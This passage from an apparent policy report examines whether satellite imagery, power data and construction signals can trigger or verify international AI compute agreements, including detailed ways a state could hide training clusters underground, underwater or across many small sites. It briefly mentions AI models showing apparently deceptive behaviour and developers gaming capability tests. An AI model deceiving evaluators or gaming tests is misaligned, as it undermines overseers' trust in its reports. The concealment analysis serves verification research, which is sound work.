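The simplest way to avoid a one-gigawatt threshold is to build a 0.95-gigawatt site. Two such sites linked by fiber would together have 1.9 gigawatts, and developers already train across several sites. The 2023 US executive order had this weakness because it counted only machines in a single data center. An agreement could add up the power of all sites that share a fast network, but the cables usually run underground and satellite images don't show who is using them.

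An alternative is to add up all of one company's sites within a region, which at least relies on ownership records. This works better in the United States than in China, where outsiders have fewer such records, but shell companies weaken it in both countries. It also brings back false alarms, because Google or Amazon could cross the threshold by building ordinary data centers for their customers.

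A state could also trigger the agreement deliberately. If the agreed response were a freeze on both sides, a country that had just moved ahead might want to finish one conspicuous site to keep its lead. A shell with real cooling equipment but no servers could look the same as a working site in an ordinary satellite picture, and by Epoch AI's cost model it would cost less than a third as much.

Naming specific sites would avoid some of these disputes, because it would leave no doubt about which buildings are covered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that the Washington Naval Treaty, a 1922 agreement among five powers to limit their fleets, listed the ships to be scrapped by name. A conditional agreement could similarly list the largest existing sites and make any expansion of them the trigger. However, the list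 wouldn't cover sites where construction began later.

### Lines that go out of date

A threshold set in megawatts allows more computing capacity every year, while one set in H100 equivalents (H100e) applies to smaller and smaller buildings. Google's Omaha site is an example of both effects. Epoch AI assigns each building there the same IT power but expects the buildings to hold very different chips.

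| Line | With the chips in Omaha's first building (2024) | With the chips projected for its fifth (2028) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of IT power | 506,000 H100e | 5.1 million H100e |
| 50,500 H100e | 100 MW | 10 MW |

By 2028, a cluster at the 2023 American threshold could need only 10 megawatts, about the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably detect. A threshold set in H100e that seemed easy to monitor when the parties signed could be nearly impossible to monitor four years later.

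Better algorithms add to the problem by letting developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. For this reason, Article 3 of the treaty proposed in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) says that its thresholds will have to come down over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the amounts of hardware it allows as apparently safe with algorithms from mid-2025, and it lets the treaty body's staff adjust the thresholds.

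Researchers disagree about how often to revise the threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose a review in Geneva at least once a year, while others cited by Scholefield and colleagues want one every couple of months. The largest number of H100e at one site doubles every seven months, so it would grow about 3.3-fold between yearly reviews. If governments couldn't agree on a new threshold, the old one would stay in force.

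The parties might not even agree on which way to move the threshold. If the trigger is meant to detect an unusually large project, they should raise the threshold as ordinary sites grow. If it is meant to detect a dangerous amount of computing capacity, they should lower the threshold as algorithms improve. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, so the parties would have to choose one before signing. According to Astral Codex Ten, neither approach would work indefinitely, because once a dangerous model needs only the hardware of a university laboratory, anyone could hide the machines.

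### Racing to the trigger

A commenter on the Conditional AI Safety Treaty objected that it would have states "race to the brink" and hope that they can stop there. The objection is stronger for a physical trigger, because everyone can see how close the threshold is. A company that expects a halt at two gigawatts has reason to fill its sites to 1.9 gigawatts quickly, store chips that a site-based trigger would not count, and finish its largest training runs before the halt. Finke expects similar behavior near the end of a limit with a fixed expiry date, as developers prepare to expand.

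The strength of the incentive to build early depends on what the agreement requires once triggered. If it freezes each country at its current size, every extra building put up before then becomes a permanent advantage. If it brings both countries down to the same level, or only opens their sites to inspectors, building early gains them much less. A freeze is simpler to check and probably easier to negotiate, but it rewards the buildup the agreement is supposed to prevent.

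For capability triggers, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which a developer acts when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. With a physical signal, the parties might act when a site is estimated at 0.7 gigawatts to protect a one-gigawatt threshold. Under the earlier assumptions, a single estimate would then catch a one-gigawatt site 91 percent of the time, but it would also set off a false alarm at 28 percent of 0.6-gigawatt sites. Companies would also start racing toward 0.7 gigawatts.

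### The case for a physical trigger

The best argument for a physical trigger is that the alternatives require rivals to trust each other's tests. Karnofsky says that the ideal test of his weapons tripwire, asking novices to build and release the weapon with a model's help, is impractical. Most real tests are question-and-answer exercises that can suggest a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report the British safety institute's own view that such evaluations can't certify a system as safe. To run them on a rival's best model, China would need access to the most valuable thing OpenAI or Anthropic owns, and the United States would need the same access to Chinese developers' models.

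Both countries can photograph large buildings without permission. Because these buildings take months to build, the trigger can go off before a training run starts, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a modest case for this choice, calling computational resources "an available proxy".

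People may also fail to honor a trigger that leaves room for interpretation. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes conditions that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed what looked like deceptive behavior. It argues that AI models have now met or nearly met all of them, and development has continued. Nobody had signed these commitments, so the example doesn't show that a real one would fail. But it suggests that people easily get used to a warning sign once it arrives, and a threshold in megawatts is harder to explain away than apparent deception.

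### The case that it tracks the wrong thing

The objection to a physical trigger is that states would sign such an agreement because they feared what a model could do, and a site's capacity is a poor guide to that. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 and probably took less computing to train. A breakthrough in training methods would not change any of the four candidate signals, so the agreement would not be triggered in the case that most worried the people who wrote it.

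The signal could also trigger when there is no new danger. Much of the growth in AI capacity serves users, and a popular shopping assistant could push a site past two gigawatts without any new frontier model. Each false alarm would make people more likely to ignore the next one. The indicator is linked to the danger only because more computing capacity produces more capable models on average. Researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite call this an empirical pattern rather than a scientific law.

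I find this objection decisive against a physical trigger that automatically halts AI development. The halt would be very expensive, error rates near the threshold are around one in five, and the measurement is only loosely related to the risk. The objection is much weaker if the trigger only leads to a simple request for more information. Scholefield and colleagues use training computation as an "initial filter" to decide which models get an audit, and a physical trigger could do the same for sites. For example, once the average of two different kinds of estimate put any site above two gigawatts, the country concerned would have 30 days to state how many chips it held, of what type, and who was using them. A false alarm would then mean some paperwork for a company, and a site kept just under the threshold would avoid only a questionnaire.

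## Could these signals check that an agreement is being kept?

A compliance check has to work for as long as the agreement lasts, whereas a trigger has to work only once, and the party being checked may be trying to defeat it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organization RAND, divides the work of checking AI rules into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers used their declared chips as they claimed, that those uses obeyed the rules, that nobody ran anything else on the same chips, and that the state had no hidden clusters. A state that intends to cheat will do so in the way inspectors are least likely to detect, so the weakest check largely determines how well the whole system works. For example, if inspectors would catch 90 percent of breaches at declared sites but only 30 percent of hidden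 clusters, a cheating state would build a hidden cluster and have a 70 percent chance of avoiding detection.

Satellite images and public records are also more useful for checking some promises than others. The table lists the obligations from the one outsiders can check best to the one they can't check at all.

| Obligation | What a violation would look like from outside | How well outsiders could check it |
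|---|---|---|
| Halt to new construction | Cleared land, steel, roofs or cooling plant that appear after the cutoff date | Well, at known sites |
| Cap on power at one site | More cooling units, generators or transformers than the cap allows | Only large excesses |
| Duty to declare sites | A large AI site that isn't on the list | They could prove a violation but not compliance |
| Cap on chips | Often nothing, sometimes extra cooling units | Poorly |
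| Limit on training runs | Nothing distinctive | Only by showing that a site is too small |
| Rule on model properties | Nothing | Not at all |

### Construction halts

The clearest evidence that outsiders can see a halt comes from Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI reports that construction of the site's second phase paused in January 2025, and infers that the phase will take longer than Microsoft first planned. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one caption to an Airbus image in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and the caption gives no end date for the pause. Microsoft also had no reason to pretend that work had stopped. But satellites are well suited to detecting a halt like this, because unfinished foundations and steel stand in the open. If they look the same in several images taken weeks apart, an observer can tell that nobody is building there without knowing why.

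Images can also expose a false claim about construction. In the Ajman case, they showed that the developer had made less progress than it claimed. If a state claimed to have halted construction but kept building, a similar series of images would show the steel going up. Buying one high-resolution image a month of each of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks would cost only about $1.2 million a year, at $1,000 per image.

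Once a building has a roof, outsiders can't see whether workers are still installing servers. A state could rush to finish its roofs before the cutoff date and fill the halls afterwards, so a halt would need a separate rule for finished shells. It would also need to define permitted upkeep. The Federation of American Scientists points out that construction and upgrades may continue at a working data center. Its October 2025 image of the first Colossus site shows an unpaved lot that builders were probably using for storage, more than a year after xAI began running chips there.

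### Power caps

A cap on a site's power is harder to check than a halt because the observer has to measure the power instead of just noticing a change. As with a trigger, an observer could easily miss a site 20 percent over the limit but would probably catch one at twice the limit.

An agreement could avoid some of this uncertainty by limiting machines that observers can count. The Federation offers the first Colossus site as a model. Its image from October 19, 2025, shows 12 gas turbines, and xAI had a permit for 15, so the Federation concludes that the company was within its limit. Observers could also count the 35 turbines photographed in April 2025, but the count couldn't settle whether the county's rules covered temporary turbines. A treaty that capped "permanent" cooling units could lead to the same dispute.

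Another option is to measure the electricity a site uses. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could get grid data by spying or place its own measuring devices, then convert the energy into an approximate number of operations. They warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and a rough calculation supports them. Colossus 2 needs about 845 watts of IT power per H100e, so 10,000 H100e of the same hardware would draw about 8.45 megawatts. At 35 percent utilization they would take 167 days to perform 10^26 operations. If they drew full power throughout, they would use:

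8.45 MW × 167 days × 24 hours ≈ 34,000 megawatt-hours, or 34 gigawatt-hours

A site running at one gigawatt all year would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours. If the observer couldn't account for 1 percent of that, the missing 88 gigawatt-hours would be enough for two and a half such runs. The observer would also need to know the chip type, because the same run on Horinger's Ascend chips would take about 84 gigawatt-hours.

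### Chips, training runs and models

An owner can exceed a cap on chips, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), by replacing old chips with newer ones, without changing anything outdoors. Outsiders can compare the chips sold with the chips they have located, but the difference is too large and uncertain to show that a particular owner is over a cap.

Inspectors inside the building could do much better. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of chips, with visits to check that a random sample of the registered chips is still in place. If an owner had secretly moved 2 percent of the chips elsewhere, a sample of 150 would very probably include at least one of them:

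1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

This works only if the owner can't fake the labels, as chip smugglers have done.

Outsiders can at most show that a site is too small to break a limit on training runs. A site with 1,000 H100e would take about 4.6 years to perform 10^26 operations. Larger sites could break the limit, and so could several small sites working together.

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to check the larger sites when inspectors have access. In *compute accounting*, the owner keeps a log of every job the chips ran. Inspectors rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, and the owner shows that the chips had too little time left over for a forbidden run. These computers would be hard to set up because each side would fear that the other had tampered with them.

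The other method limits the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, enough for sending text to users but not for combining training results with other groups. Inspectors would have to see the wiring, but not the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology.

A rule on model properties might require developers, before releasing a model widely, to test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Nothing outside a data center shows whether anyone ran the test. Baker and colleagues say that testing the public version of a model would miss models that a developer uses only internally, and that a dishonest developer might recognize the test and change the answers. They are more hopeful about *confidential computing*, a chip feature that lets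 one party run an agreed test on another's model without seeing the model itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

### How much weight should outside evidence carry?

Researchers disagree about how much an agreement could rely on evidence gathered from outside. Wasil and colleagues treat such evidence as one part of a large set of tools. They list ten methods, with an example of how a state might evade each.

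| Method | What it needs from the monitored state | Example of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other remote sensing | Nothing | Building underground, or pumping the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Nothing | Disguising the power use, or building inside a power plant |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Strict secrecy and a small staff |
| Customs data | Nothing | Making chips at home, or using older ones |
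| Financial intelligence | Nothing | Shell companies |
| Data center inspections | Access | Hiding hardware, or altering logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Access | Hiding production capacity |
| AI developer inspections | Access | Hiding code, or moving the work to an unregistered organization |
| Chip location tracking | Agreed chip design | Altering the chip, or faking its location |
| Automatic reporting by chips | Agreed chip design | Altering the chip's basic software |

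They argue that the strengths of one method can cover the weaknesses of another. This is plausible, but they leave estimates of how difficult or expensive each evasion would be to later research. They say that heat from chips is difficult to mask, yet they list pumping it into a lake as a way to mask it. Without cost estimates, it isn't clear whether this is a serious option for a state or merely a possible one.

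Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. The first of their three reasons is that a hidden site could be small. A data center with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Twenty such sites, with 100,000 H100s in total, could perform 10^26 operations in 17 days at 35 percent utilization. If spreading the work made the run 30 percent slower, it would take about 22 days, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily accept that delay.

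They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. They cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power goes to uses other than AI, so a search for data centers would lead inspectors to many irrelevant buildings, some of which house secret government networks. Finally, fewer than 20 factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch at the start of the supply chain.

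They concede that searching for buildings might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips, and they recommend monitoring both buildings and chips. At the same power per chip, 50,000 H100s need about 60 megawatts. But Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same computing capacity would need only about 9 megawatts four years later.

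Chip tracking would start with a large gap, because nobody has kept a central record of the millions of chips already in use. Investigators can take a long time to trace even 50,000, as the smuggling cases show. Tracking would work best for chips made after the agreement, if both countries opened their factories to inspectors.

Baker and colleagues give outside evidence a still smaller role. They describe six *layers* of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement:

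- security features built into AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure the chips' power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

One paper lists satellite images and open sources among 15 supplements that either can't complete any of the four tasks or that a state could clearly get around. Its co-authors include Lennart Heim, who had earlier criticized satellite images.

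Even so, Baker and colleagues see an indirect benefit from satellites. A state that built underwater to hide from them might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and an employee could reveal the project. Hiding from satellites would therefore be more expensive and involve more potential informants.

Their ranking compares methods that work now with some that don't yet exist. They write that the chip-based layer and the two layers that use external devices will probably be open to evasion until researchers solve several hard problems. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could start soon, but their effectiveness is unclear. These methods depend on how many people are involved, and published contributor lists range from 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A state could use a much smaller and more closely watched team, and AI may reduce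 the number of engineers it needs. Satellite images are weaker than a perfected chip feature would be, but they would be one of the few tools with a track record if an agreement were signed next year.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends using satellite images alongside other sources to check future agreements. Its two case studies, Ajman and Colossus, concern commercial companies, whereas Scher and Thiergart imagine a state that spends billions of dollars on cheating. Evidence that satellites can catch a careless company doesn't answer their objection. But their objection doesn't count against using images to check a halt at known sites, since nothing has to be found there.

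### Choosing where to inspect

Outside evidence is most useful for deciding which places inspectors should visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already uses it this way. According to Wasil and colleagues, the agency routinely uses satellite images to plan inspections and to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities. The Federation notes that the agency has its own team of image analysts.

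These signals are useful because states usually accept only a small number of inspections. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026, allowed each side 18 a year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. If one of them were breaking the agreement, inspectors making 18 random visits would have a 3.6 percent chance of finding it.

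Now suppose that analysts first examine images of all 500 and mark the suspicious ones, and that they mark 80 percent of guilty sites and 20 percent of innocent ones. Inspectors would then choose among about 100 sites:

0.80 × (18 ÷ 100) ≈ 14 percent

Screening would make the inspections about four times as effective, even if analysts wrongly flagged one innocent site in five. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that an error rate too high for an automatic trigger can be acceptable if the next step is an inspection. The calculation assumes that the guilty site is among the 500 on the list.

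Inspectors can also use satellite images to time their visits. The IAEA visits nuclear facilities during construction to make sure that builders aren't adding hidden rooms or piping, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers. Images would show when the foundations were laid but the roof wasn't yet on.

Outside evidence can also test whether a state's declaration is complete. Suppose outsiders find 30 large AI sites in a country by their own methods, and the country then hands over a list. If the list leaves out 10 percent of its sites, and those are as easy to find as the others, the chance that all 30 appear on it is small:

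0.9^30 ≈ 4 percent

A complete match would therefore be good evidence against careless or widespread omissions, but weak evidence against a few deliberate ones, because a state would omit the sites it had hidden best. The test also fails if the outsiders learned about the sites from the same announcements that the state used to write its list.

These signals are better at raising doubts about compliance than at confirming it, because a single large AI site missing from the list would be a clear reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating the response gradually, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, and only later to a temporary shutdown of chips or partial penalties. Wasil and colleagues propose following the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections of places that another member finds suspicious.

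A state might fear that a list of its sites would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite the same risk. They also report that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on governments in the same way, and an accused state could question the motives of the country that supplied the intelligence.

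### What SALT I protected

The first treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons, signed in May 1972 after the SALT I talks, relied almost entirely on outside observation. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. One of the two treaties, the Interim Agreement, prohibited both countries from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. The countries checked compliance with satellites rather than inspectors on the ground, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022).

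In Article V, which *1972 SALT I* reproduces, each party promises to check compliance by *national technical means*, not to interfere with the other's means, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used to monitor a treaty without entering the other party's territory. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, for all five of their methods that need nothing from the monitored state.

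An AI agreement could copy all three. The ban on interference would cover jamming or blinding a satellite. As written, though, it protects only the parties' own sensors, so it wouldn't stop a government from asking its own commercial satellite companies to withhold images, as the United States did in 2026. An agreement that relied on public evidence would have to ban such requests too.

The ban on concealment does not require either party to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*. The same exception for data centers would let Amazon keep designing buildings with no visible cooling plant and let Chinese builders keep putting substations indoors. A state that began roofing over its cooling yards after signing might be breaking the ban, but it could say it wanted to reduce noise.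 Negotiators could avoid arguments about motives by requiring visible features instead, such as uncovered cooling equipment and a set number of days between finishing the foundations and closing the roof.

The treaties also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could discuss compliance and ambiguous situations, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes one ambiguous case. The first Soviet violation it alleges concerns new silos that were also described as launch control facilities. From above, a hole for a missile and a hole for a control room can look much alike. A large new hall beside a declared data center could cause the same problem if one side called it a warehouse and the other an undeclared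 cluster.

### Where the comparison fails

SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could see and which are themselves part of a weapon, since a land-based missile can't be fired without one. A data center is further from the danger, which lies in the model trained there, and satellites can't see the model.

The Interim Agreement left a similar gap. Article IV let both sides modernize and replace the missiles and launchers it covered, so a better missile could go into an old silo. The equivalent gap for AI, new chips in an old hall, would be much larger.

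The comparison with nuclear reactors fails for other reasons. The IAEA can put numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, which is dangerous and hard to obtain. Scher and Thiergart think states would have to treat AI chips as seriously, but they admit that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find. Chips look like other computers from a distance and have no notable physical signature. Most also belong to private companies that use them for ordinary business. Inspectors at a reactor may learn secrets about its design, but inspectors with full access to an AI data center could copy the model itself, which might be worth more than the building.

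An AI agreement that limits computing would also weaken over time in a way that SALT I didn't, since a launcher counted as one launcher throughout the life of that treaty. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could prevent a particular AI capability indefinitely by limiting computing. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defenses against what those systems can do.

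## How much computing capacity could a state hide?

Inspectors can visit only the places they know about or suspect, so the strength of an agreement depends on how much computing capacity a state could hide from them. A state might hide a site's existence, or the purpose or computing capacity of a known site.

Hiding a site completely is hardest, because the builder has to keep it secret from satellite analysts, utilities, suppliers and its own workforce, possibly for years. Hiding its purpose is easier, because a cluster that trains a model gives off the same heat as one that answers users' questions, and a building with a lot of cooling equipment may look like a factory from above. Hiding the contents can be easier still, because the owner doesn't have to disguise anything outdoors.

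Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relays a claim, attributed to an American official, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has a data center in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States believed that DeepSeek had used such chips to train its V4 model, probably in breach of export rules, but was unsure how the company had obtained them. A satellite image could have shown the building and its cooling plant, but not which chips were inside, whether they had trained V4, or how DeepSeek had obtained them.

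A state could also understate the capacity of a visible site. Colossus 2 has about 1,246 megawatts of IT power. If its owner declared only nine-tenths of that, the undeclared tenth would hold about 148,000 H100 equivalents, almost twice the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. At 35 percent utilization, those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight weeks. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so they wouldn't reveal the difference. Inspectors who could count the chips inside would be much more likely to detect it, and a state that expected them would have to put its extra chips at an undeclared site.

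### The power behind 500,000 H100e

Consider an undeclared cluster of 500,000 H100e, about half the capacity of Stargate Abilene. Nvidia's data sheet rates an H100 at 700 watts, so with H100s the chips alone would need:

500,000 × 700 W = 350 MW

The servers around them need more. From Nvidia's data sheet for a complete H100 server, Scher and Thiergart get about 130 megawatts for 100,000 chips, or 650 megawatts for this cluster. Adding Epoch AI's 14 percent for equipment outside the servers gives:

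650 MW × 1.14 ≈ 741 MW of IT power

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts, including servers and network equipment. At that rate, 500,000 H100s would draw about 750 megawatts.

Newer chips need much less. The GPU in Nvidia's GB200 draws 1,200 watts and performs 5.0 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so the same capacity takes fewer chips:

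500,000 × 1.98 ÷ 5.0 = 198,000 chips

198,000 × 1,200 W × 1.74 ≈ 413 MW of IT power

The table adds two other cases, scaled from Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and for the last building planned at Google's Omaha site.

| Chips | IT power for 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 1,050 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 741 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 | 413 MW |
| Chips projected for Omaha in 2028 | 98 MW |

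xAI's first Colossus site needed about 300 megawatts when *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) ranked it as the most powerful AI supercomputer in the world. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the hidden GB200 cluster would need about 578 megawatts of facility power, nearly twice as much. A Chinese project that had only Ascend chips would need as much IT power as Amazon's whole New Carlisle campus. Smuggled Nvidia chips would therefore help a state hide a cluster as well as build one, because they cut the power and heat by more than half.

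Space is a smaller problem. At 72 chips to a rack, 198,000 chips fill 2,750 racks, which occupy less than 2,000 square meters of floor, not counting aisles, pipes and electrical rooms.

The cluster would also need technicians on site day and night, and any of them could become an informant. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 198,000 chips would have one about every 15 minutes. Software can deal with many of these, but Teague and colleagues note that common repairs, such as reseating a network plug or cleaning dust off a fiber, are done by hand.

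### Underground halls and converted factories

No method of hiding a cluster removes every sign of it. Even if the building is disguised, someone has to supply the chips and electricity, and the heat has to go somewhere.

| Method | What an observer loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Underground hall | Roofs, halls and much of the equipment yard | Excavation, power supply, heat outlets |
| Converted factory | New construction | Steady power demand, extra cooling plant |
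| Underwater capsules | Buildings, and usually the heat | Shipyard work, cable-laying, repair ships |
| Many small sites | Any one conspicuous site | Total power and chips, and more staff to keep quiet |
| Training across distant sites | The need for one large cluster | The same totals, plus data links between sites |

Teague and colleagues describe how a builder could put halls in mines or dug-out caverns, present the work as mining or civil engineering, and generate power off the grid. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from any other tunnel. They also point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a hidden site this way, though it would then have to hide a nuclear project too.

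The heat is harder to explain away. Cooling towers that removed 413 megawatts entirely by evaporation would turn about 15 million liters of water into vapor every day. A state could send the heat into a river or the sea instead, but the site would then have to be near a large body of water, which would narrow the area analysts had to search.

Teague and colleagues think an ordinary industrial building would be the easiest disguise. Trucks already deliver equipment there, workers already come and go, and the outside may need little new construction. Cooling equipment can still reveal such a site if it is unusual for the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters, and a row of towers would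 look odd beside a building that size but not beside a large factory.

Power demand is a similar clue. A data center draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after hours. But refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, continuous industrial processes and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government count of 137 such mines in the United States, totaling about 10,275 megawatts, with individual sites of up to 500 megawatts. A steady load is a reason to look more closely at a building, but it doesn't identify a training cluster.

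Teague and colleagues expect land-based sites to be much easier to build unnoticed than underwater ones, but easier to find once they are running. This ranking is plausible, but they studied only underwater sites in detail and wrote just a few sentences about the alternatives.

### Under the sea

Nobody has built an underwater data center near the size of the hypothetical cluster that Teague and colleagues studied, which would have 100,000 H100e and draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Microsoft's Project Natick ran a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander opened a partly submerged site near Shanghai that was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026. The hypothetical cluster would need 65 to 87 times as much power as the Shanghai site.

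Seawater is an excellent coolant, and it also hides the heat. The rise in temperature depends on how much water flows past:

Temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the cluster × mixing depth)

Take 200 megawatts from a cluster 100 meters wide, with the heat mixing through 10 meters of water and a current of 0.17 meters a second:

200,000,000 W ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3 °C

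Coastal currents usually disperse a cluster's heat, and the sea's surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so thermal satellites would probably see nothing unusual. HotSat-2's sharp images don't solve the problem, because it measures a different infrared band from the ones oceanographers use to correct for water vapor and get accurate sea temperatures. The heat would be easier to see in still water. Teague and colleagues calculate a rise of about 0.7 °C in a sheltered bay or lake, and about 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm surface layer doesn't mix with the water below.

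Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but only within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers. A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from its coast, so foreign sensors would usually have to be inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum, so someone would probably have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm what was there.

Outsiders have a better chance of detecting an underwater cluster during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and Teague and colleagues guess that 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can look for those that stop broadcasting. Steel pressure hulls come from a small number of shipyards, which analysts already watch for submarine construction. None of this would help if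 the state laid its cables before monitoring began.

Repairs are the main reason to doubt that a state would hide a training cluster underwater. Fewer than 1 percent of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but the failed ones stayed off until a crew raised the capsule. A training cluster needs technicians far more often. The builder could install many spare machines and network links instead, at great expense, or send repair ships that satellites could photograph. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a wealthy state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency would try it.

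### Many small sites

Smaller sites are harder to recognize because, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe, their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100e, which draws about 10 megawatts, usually has cooling towers or a large chiller plant. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100 H100e, everything fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

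Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts as the smallest size that satellites reliably detect comes from a single test. Researcher Joshua Clymer's program for classifying buildings in satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that a state that actively conceals its sites could hide clusters of 10,000 H100e and possibly, with difficulty, 100,000.

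A state could spread the 413 megawatts over five sites of about 83 megawatts each. Satellites could photograph all five, but each might pass for a commercial cloud data center, so this would mostly hide their purpose. To hide the sites' existence from satellites, the state would probably want to keep each one below 10 megawatts, which would take about 42 sites. With the chips projected for Omaha in 2028, ten such sites would be enough.

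Hidden data centers would be hard to pick out from the world's other data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

But each extra site needs its own power connection, deliveries and staff, and so gives investigators another chance. Suppose that each of the 42 sites has a 5 percent chance of discovery and that the chances are independent. The probability that investigators find none is:

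0.95^42 ≈ 12 percent

Investigators who found one site could question its workers and trace its suppliers, which might lead them to other sites. A state could reduce that risk by keeping the sites separate, with different staff and front companies, but that would make them harder to run as one cluster.

### Training across distant sites

Low-bandwidth training reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes, so the sites don't need the very fast links that connect chips within one building.

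OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run showed that training across several large sites works. Baker and colleagues list the growing success of decentralized training as a challenge for inspectors searching for undeclared clusters. But OpenAI is a company operating openly with well-connected data centers, so its run doesn't show that a state could do the same with 42 small sites while hiding the traffic between them.

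The slowdown from spreading a run across sites is also uncertain. Scher and Thiergart assumed, rather than measured, a 30 percent slowdown for twenty sites. The table shows how long 500,000 H100e at 35 percent utilization would need to perform 10^27 operations, twice the size of Grok 4's run.

| Slowdown from distance | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|
| None, all chips at one site | 33 days |
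| 30 percent longer | 43 days |
| Twice as long | 67 days |

Even if the distance between sites doubled the training time, the run would take less than ten weeks. That delay would hardly deter a state willing to build the sites in secret. But spreading the run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips the state must obtain, so the best evidence of a hidden run may come from the supply chain.

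### How many chips could a state divert?

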